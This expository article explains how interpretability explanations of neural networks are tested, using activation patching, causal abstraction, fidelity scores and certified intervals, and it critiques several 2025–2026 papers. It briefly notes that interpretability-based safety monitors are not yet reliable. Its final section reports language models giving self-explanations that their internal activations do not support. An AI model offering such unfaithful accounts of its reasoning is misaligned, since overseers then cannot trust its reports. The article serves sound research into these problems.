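*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how this has changed priorities at Anthropic. The company's interpretability team had long aimed to break networks into understandable components and explain how they interact, which is also the aim of a concept graph. By December 2026 it had shifted towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey, who helped develop both attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders, writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations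 into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

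## Testing whether the links are what the network computes

Before anyone relies on an explanation, researchers have to test it, and even a short one needs several tests. Take the sentence "The network answered 'riding a bike' because it detected a wheel, which is part of a bicycle." It contains four claims about the network, and readers also assume that the writer added nothing. Any of the five can fail while the others hold:

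| Claim | Test | Control | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network uses the "wheel" node | Change the node and measure the "riding a bike" score | Make an equally large change in a random direction | Both changes have the same effect |
| The name fits | Run new pictures of wheels through the network | Use other round things, such as clocks and plates | The node is just as active on clocks |
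| Influence runs from "wheel" to "bicycle" | Change "wheel" and measure "bicycle" | Change an unlinked node that is equally correlated with "bicycle" | Both changes have the same effect |
| The relation is "part of" | Change "wheel" where the wheel is attached to the bicycle | Make the same change where the wheel lies beside the frame | "Bicycle" changes equally in both |
| The text adds nothing | Turn each sentence back into a link | Give the writer the same graph without that link | The writer produces the same sentence |

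Passing one test is little evidence that a model would pass the others. A model with a reasoning shortcut passes the first test but fails the second, because the concept it uses has the wrong name. The Visual Genome test for "part of" checked only whether both concepts were active, so it supports neither the third claim nor the fourth.

### Ablation, swapping and whole graphs

Researchers can replace a node's activation with the one it had on another input, instead of ablating the node. This is called activation patching or interchange intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that this method uses only values that the network produces on real inputs.

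A common example uses the language model GPT-2 Small and the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The behaviour score is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". In a corrupted version of the prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the behaviour score is low. Researchers copy one component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and calculate

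recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

If the clean prompt scores 3, the corrupted one −1 and the patched run 2, recovery is 3/4.

Two further tests apply to a whole graph. A sufficiency test keeps the graph's nodes and links, removes everything else, and checks whether the network still gives the same answers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measure this with the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the answers differ. A completeness test removes the graph's nodes and keeps everything else. If the behaviour survives, something outside the graph must support it. *Position* (2026) lists completeness among the assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. Its example is a well-known study of the Mary and John task that did not state whether its circuit included every pathway.

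### A backup path and an unnatural state

The following invented network has a main route from "wheel" to "bicycle", and a backup that becomes active only if the main route fails:

main = wheel

backup = max(0, wheel − main)

dark = max(0, 3 − light)

bicycle = main + backup − dark

In the photograph under test, "wheel" is 1 and "light" is 5. Across all photographs in the dataset, "light" stays between 4 and 6.

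| Intervention | Main | Backup | Dark | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set main to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set backup to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set main to 0 and hold backup at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set light to 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Swap in a light value of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating only the main route leaves "bicycle" at 1, so the ablation misses the link's effect, just as gradient scores can miss an effect when a unit is saturated. The link's effect appears only when the researcher also holds the backup at its original value. A graph that contains only the main route passes the sufficiency test because "bicycle" stays at 1 without the backup, but it fails the completeness test because "bicycle" also stays at 1 without the main route.

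The "light" unit has the opposite problem. Setting it to zero lowers "bicycle" by 3, more than any other change in the table, but no photograph in the dataset gives "light" a value near zero. Swapping in a value from another photograph has no effect, so the network's answer does not depend on brightness for these photographs, though it might for photographs taken at night. Swaps are safer than ablations because they use values that occur in actual photographs, but they can still create unnatural combinations, such as the activations for a wheel in the middle of an empty sky.

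### Causal Concept Graphs

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (March 2026), Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz proposed a graph for language models whose links are supposed to be causal. They ran 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks through GPT-2 Medium and recorded its activations at layer 12 of 24, averaged over the tokens of each question. A sparse autoencoder turned each average into 256 features, of which exactly 13 were active.

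For each benchmark, they took the 64 features that were active most often and fitted a linear model:

C ≈ C W

C has a row for each question and a column for each feature, and W_ij is the weight of the link from feature i to feature j. The model predicts each feature as a weighted sum of the others. Training penalises prediction errors, large numbers of links, and loops. The three graphs had 226 to 260 links, about 6% of the possible pairs.

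To test a graph, Meherab and colleagues calculate an ablation effect, Δ, for individual features. It is the change in the predictions for the features that i links to when i is set to zero, summed over the questions and averaged over the linked features. The Causal Fidelity Score then compares 20 selected features with 20 random ones:

score = average of Δ(selected feature) / Δ(random feature)

The calculation replaces any denominator below 0.001 with 0.001 and any ratio above 10 with 10. These are the average scores over the three benchmarks:

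| How the method selects features | Score |
|---|---|
| Most outgoing links in the graph | 5.654 |
| Largest variance in activation | 3.382 |
| Largest activation | 2.479 |
| At random | 1.032 |

Meherab and colleagues call the difference in Δ between selected and random features "direct evidence" that the graph identifies features with a large causal reach. But the paper's equation 5 carries out the ablation on CW, the output of the fitted linear model. In a linear model, setting feature i to zero changes the prediction for feature j by exactly i's activation times W_ij, so the formula reduces to

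Δ_i = total activation of i × average weight of i's outgoing links

Anyone can calculate the score from the recorded activations and the fitted weights without running GPT-2 again. The paper's description of the score doesn't mention running GPT-2 with a changed activation.

In the co-activation example, the boat and gull units both depend on "water", and the gull unit's activation is always 1.5 times the boat unit's. A linear model could therefore include a link from boat to gull with a weight of 1.5. Changing the boat unit's activation from 6 to 0 would lower the linear model's predicted gull activation from 9 to 0, but the gull unit's actual activation in the network would stay at 9.

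A more basic obstacle is that the features at layer 12, like nodes in the same layer of a co-activation graph, don't pass values to one another, so removing one can't affect the other 63. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that a single layer may not capture reasoning that spans several, and that a linear model is a simplification.

### What the Causal Fidelity Score measures

The score can show that features with many outgoing links have larger effects in the linear model than random features do, but even this comparison is weak. Random features often have no outgoing links, which makes their Δ zero, so many ratios reached the cap of 10. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge this, consider the published score a lower bound as a result, and suggest choosing random features only from those with outgoing links.

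Calling the score a "lower bound" seems generous. Suppose ten of the 20 random features have no outgoing links, so their ratios are all 10, and the other ten ratios average 1.3. The score is then 5.65, almost the published figure, although the selected features are only slightly stronger than the random features that have links. The gap between 5.654 and 2.479 has a similar weakness. Selecting features by their outgoing links excludes features without any, while selecting by activation may include some of them, each contributing a ratio of 0.

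The random score of 1.032 is hard to reconcile with the caveat. If a tenth of the features had no outgoing links, about 9% of random pairs would normally reach the cap, and the average would be at least 1.7. The random score is also identical to three decimal places on all three benchmarks, although their graphs differ. The researchers may have calculated this baseline differently.

The method could still be useful for proposing candidate relations. It needs no labelled concepts, and its graphs are small enough to inspect. Meherab and colleagues advise treating the graphs as partial evidence.

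### Running the test in GPT-2

Testing whether one feature influences another requires features from two layers, such as 12 and 16, with links fitted from the earlier layer to the later one. Researchers would run new questions through GPT-2 Medium, subtract one layer-12 feature from the activations at every token, run the rest of the network, and measure the layer-16 features. Each run would test all of that feature's outgoing links, so 64 features and 300 questions would take 19,200 runs, which is manageable for a model with 355 million parameters.

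The most important control is a set of feature pairs that are as strongly correlated as the linked pairs but have no link in the graph. If removing the earlier feature changes the later one equally in both sets, the graph adds nothing to a table of correlations. Researchers should also subtract random directions of the same size, and repeat the test with swapped values instead of zeros in case zero is an unnatural state. They should check that the weights predict both the order and the sign of the measured changes, since equation 5 drops the sign by taking absolute values.

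### Testing a whole graph by causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a stricter test because it treats the whole graph as an algorithm and checks whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm does. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm has a node for "first pair matches", a node for "second pair matches", and a final node that compares them.

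Suppose the input is circle, circle, star, moon. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". In another input the first pair is circle, star, which doesn't match. If a researcher copies the value of "first pair matches" from that input into the original run, the algorithm has two pairs that don't match and answers "yes". The network passes this test if swapping the corresponding activations also changes its answer to "yes". The overall score is

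interchange intervention accuracy = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer / all swaps

The researcher must first decide which activations correspond to each node. In earlier work on networks trained on this task, researchers found no groups of individual units that fitted the algorithm, but they found directions that did after rotating a layer's activations. The choice of directions is called a mapping, and researchers usually train it to maximize the accuracy.

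### Different explanations that pass the same tests

Méloux and colleagues studied a network small enough to try every explanation of a certain kind. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR. They found 85 circuits with no circuit error. On average, each circuit's units could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways that were consistent with their activations. They also tested two algorithms by swapping activations and found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

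As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but left many. Choosing the simplest interpretation didn't leave only one either. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but they argue that someone would have to show why.

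An even more serious problem is that the mapping itself can perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. Each input produces different activations, so a flexible mapping can identify the input and choose activations that lead to the required answer. The paper also reports 100% accuracy on a task like the Mary and John one with untrained language models, whose weights were still random.

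Simple mappings can mislead too, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features*. Their thought experiment adds a unit to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. Another direction controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". With invented numbers:

| Subject | Gender | Number | Gender + number | Number − gender | Verb |
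|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −3 | −1 | −4 | 2 | is |
| The woman | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 | is |
| The man, after the swap | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | are |

The swap copies "gender + number" from the woman's sentence into the man's and leaves "number − gender" unchanged. The verb changes to "are" because the difference in gender shifts the value along the number direction. This makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb, although the gender unit is connected to nothing and swapping it alone would have no effect. Sutter and colleagues report such spurious features with linear mappings in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

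### Limiting the mappings and testing new inputs

The usual reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. The 2025 paper recommends linear mappings where there is reason to believe the network encodes the concept linearly. This restriction rules out the most extreme cases, but *Parasite Features* shows that it isn't enough.

Testing on new inputs is probably the better safeguard. In the experiments with randomly initialised and trained language models, a complex mapping could reach near-perfect accuracy, but accuracy was low when test sentences used names absent from training. Geiger and colleagues agree that a complex mapping gives control over a network, but argue that a good explanation should also predict behaviour in unfamiliar cases. If a network really compares pairs, the same algorithm should work when the shapes are replaced with arrows pointing up or down. They cite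 evidence that locating such variables with linear mappings helps predict a model's answers on unfamiliar versions of a task.

An average score can also hide where an explanation fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore groups inputs by whether swaps between them work as the algorithm predicts, then trains a classifier to recognise the inputs for which the explanation is faithful. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between the network and the algorithm under interventions such as swaps does not by itself establish which part of the network represents each variable.

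Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But a doctor who reads that a classifier reported pneumonia because of a shadow on the lung needs to know whether another explanation, based on the word "portable", passed the same tests.

### Choosing interventions that separate the candidates

If several explanations fit the data, the most informative intervention is one for which they predict different responses. To test the rules "kitchen if cabinet" and "kitchen if oven" against each other, for example, one can show the network a cabinet without an oven. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that repeatedly picks an intervention for which the remaining candidates make different predictions, observes the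 network's response, and discards the candidates that predicted something else. It stops when the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every allowed intervention.

The researchers tested the procedure on pictures of three handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink matched the size of the digit, so a network could use either shape or colour. Ordinary networks made no errors on new pictures of this kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per picture to certify what a network was responding to.

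The certificate holds only if the correct explanation is among the original candidates. In some networks, information bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, like the backup path in the bicycle example. Certificates for interventions on that unit could then be wrong without warning. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these invalid certificates. A few random checks are therefore worth adding to any test designed around a particular set of explanations.

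### How certain a score is

All these scores come from a limited sample of inputs and interventions. Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when the results look good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) requires researchers to state which inputs and interventions a score covers, then gives a confidence interval that stays valid however often they check the results. Researchers can also test likely failures more heavily, as long as they reweight the results to match the original plan.

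For a score between 0 and 1 and a sample size fixed in advance, a standard formula gives the number of runs:

n ≥ ln(2 / δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. A margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 runs. Asiaee's preferred method adapts to how much the scores vary, and in the experiments it needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs for certification than a simpler method that is also valid under repeated checking.

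On the Mary and John task, Asiaee tested five circuits in GPT-2 Small, each with 3 to 13 attention heads (the parts of an attention layer). Average recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. The method certified a recovery of at least 0.95 for all five circuits, and the largest required 357 samples. These results don't identify which of the five is the right explanation.

The score also depends heavily on the interventions. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee kept the 256 of 512 units in one layer whose activations varied most, and compared the result with the original network. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 68.9%, so the score can't be interpreted without the swap rate.

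The guarantee covers the estimate of a stated average, and Asiaee says explicitly that it doesn't establish whether an explanation captures the network's causal structure. For example, a certified interval around the Causal Fidelity Score would make the score a more precise measure of the fitted linear model but provide no new evidence about GPT-2.

### Comparing a written explanation with the network's activity

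Text needs its own test, even if the graph is correct. Grounded fidelity similarly tests rules by scoring what the reader sees. *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model's explanations of its own answers with the model's activations. It uses questions with one intermediate step, such as the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*. The answer is Sweden, and the intermediate step is Ingmar Bergman.

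Researchers asked two sizes of Gemma 2 for an answer and then for a short justification. They then used Selfie, a method that has a language model describe its own activations in words, to decode seven layers at the last token of the film's title. They counted an explanation as faithful if the person it named appeared in the decoded text for at least one of those layers.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
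|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 24.7% | 28.9% |
| Explanation names the correct intermediate step | 62.3% | 52.9% |
| Decoded text contains the correct intermediate step | 17.8% | 21.6% |
| Explanation counts as faithful | 22.8% | 23.6% |

Bhan and colleagues call a model an "explainer parrot" if its answer is correct and its explanation names the correct intermediate step, but the decoded text doesn't support the explanation. They report that this happened for 37.9% of the smaller model's correct answers and 40.4% of the larger one's. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper's other results imply about 73% and 29%. The paper also sorts results into five cases that are supposed not to overlap, but the larger model's shares add up to 104%.

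The low faithfulness scores may be partly due to the decoder. It found the correct intermediate step for only about a fifth of the questions, and an explanation that names the right person can't pass unless the decoder finds that person too. Bhan and colleagues also warn that they may have examined too small a part of the network. They describe their method as a measure of consistency between the explanation and the activations, since it can't capture all of the model's reasoning.

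A match is also limited evidence. The activations for *Persona* might contain information about Bergman whenever the film is mentioned, even if the model doesn't use that information to find the country. *CAuSE* (2025) trains a system to explain a classifier in words, using swaps during training so that the system's internal states have to respond to interventions as the classifier's do. This is a stronger requirement than copying the classifier's answers, but several mappings might satisfy it.

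For the film question, researchers could change only the part of the activations that encodes the director, for example from Ingmar Bergman to François Truffaut. If the model uses that information, its answer should change from Sweden to France. They could then ask for an explanation with the change still in place. If the answer is France but the explanation still names Bergman, the explanation does not describe the step that produced the answer.
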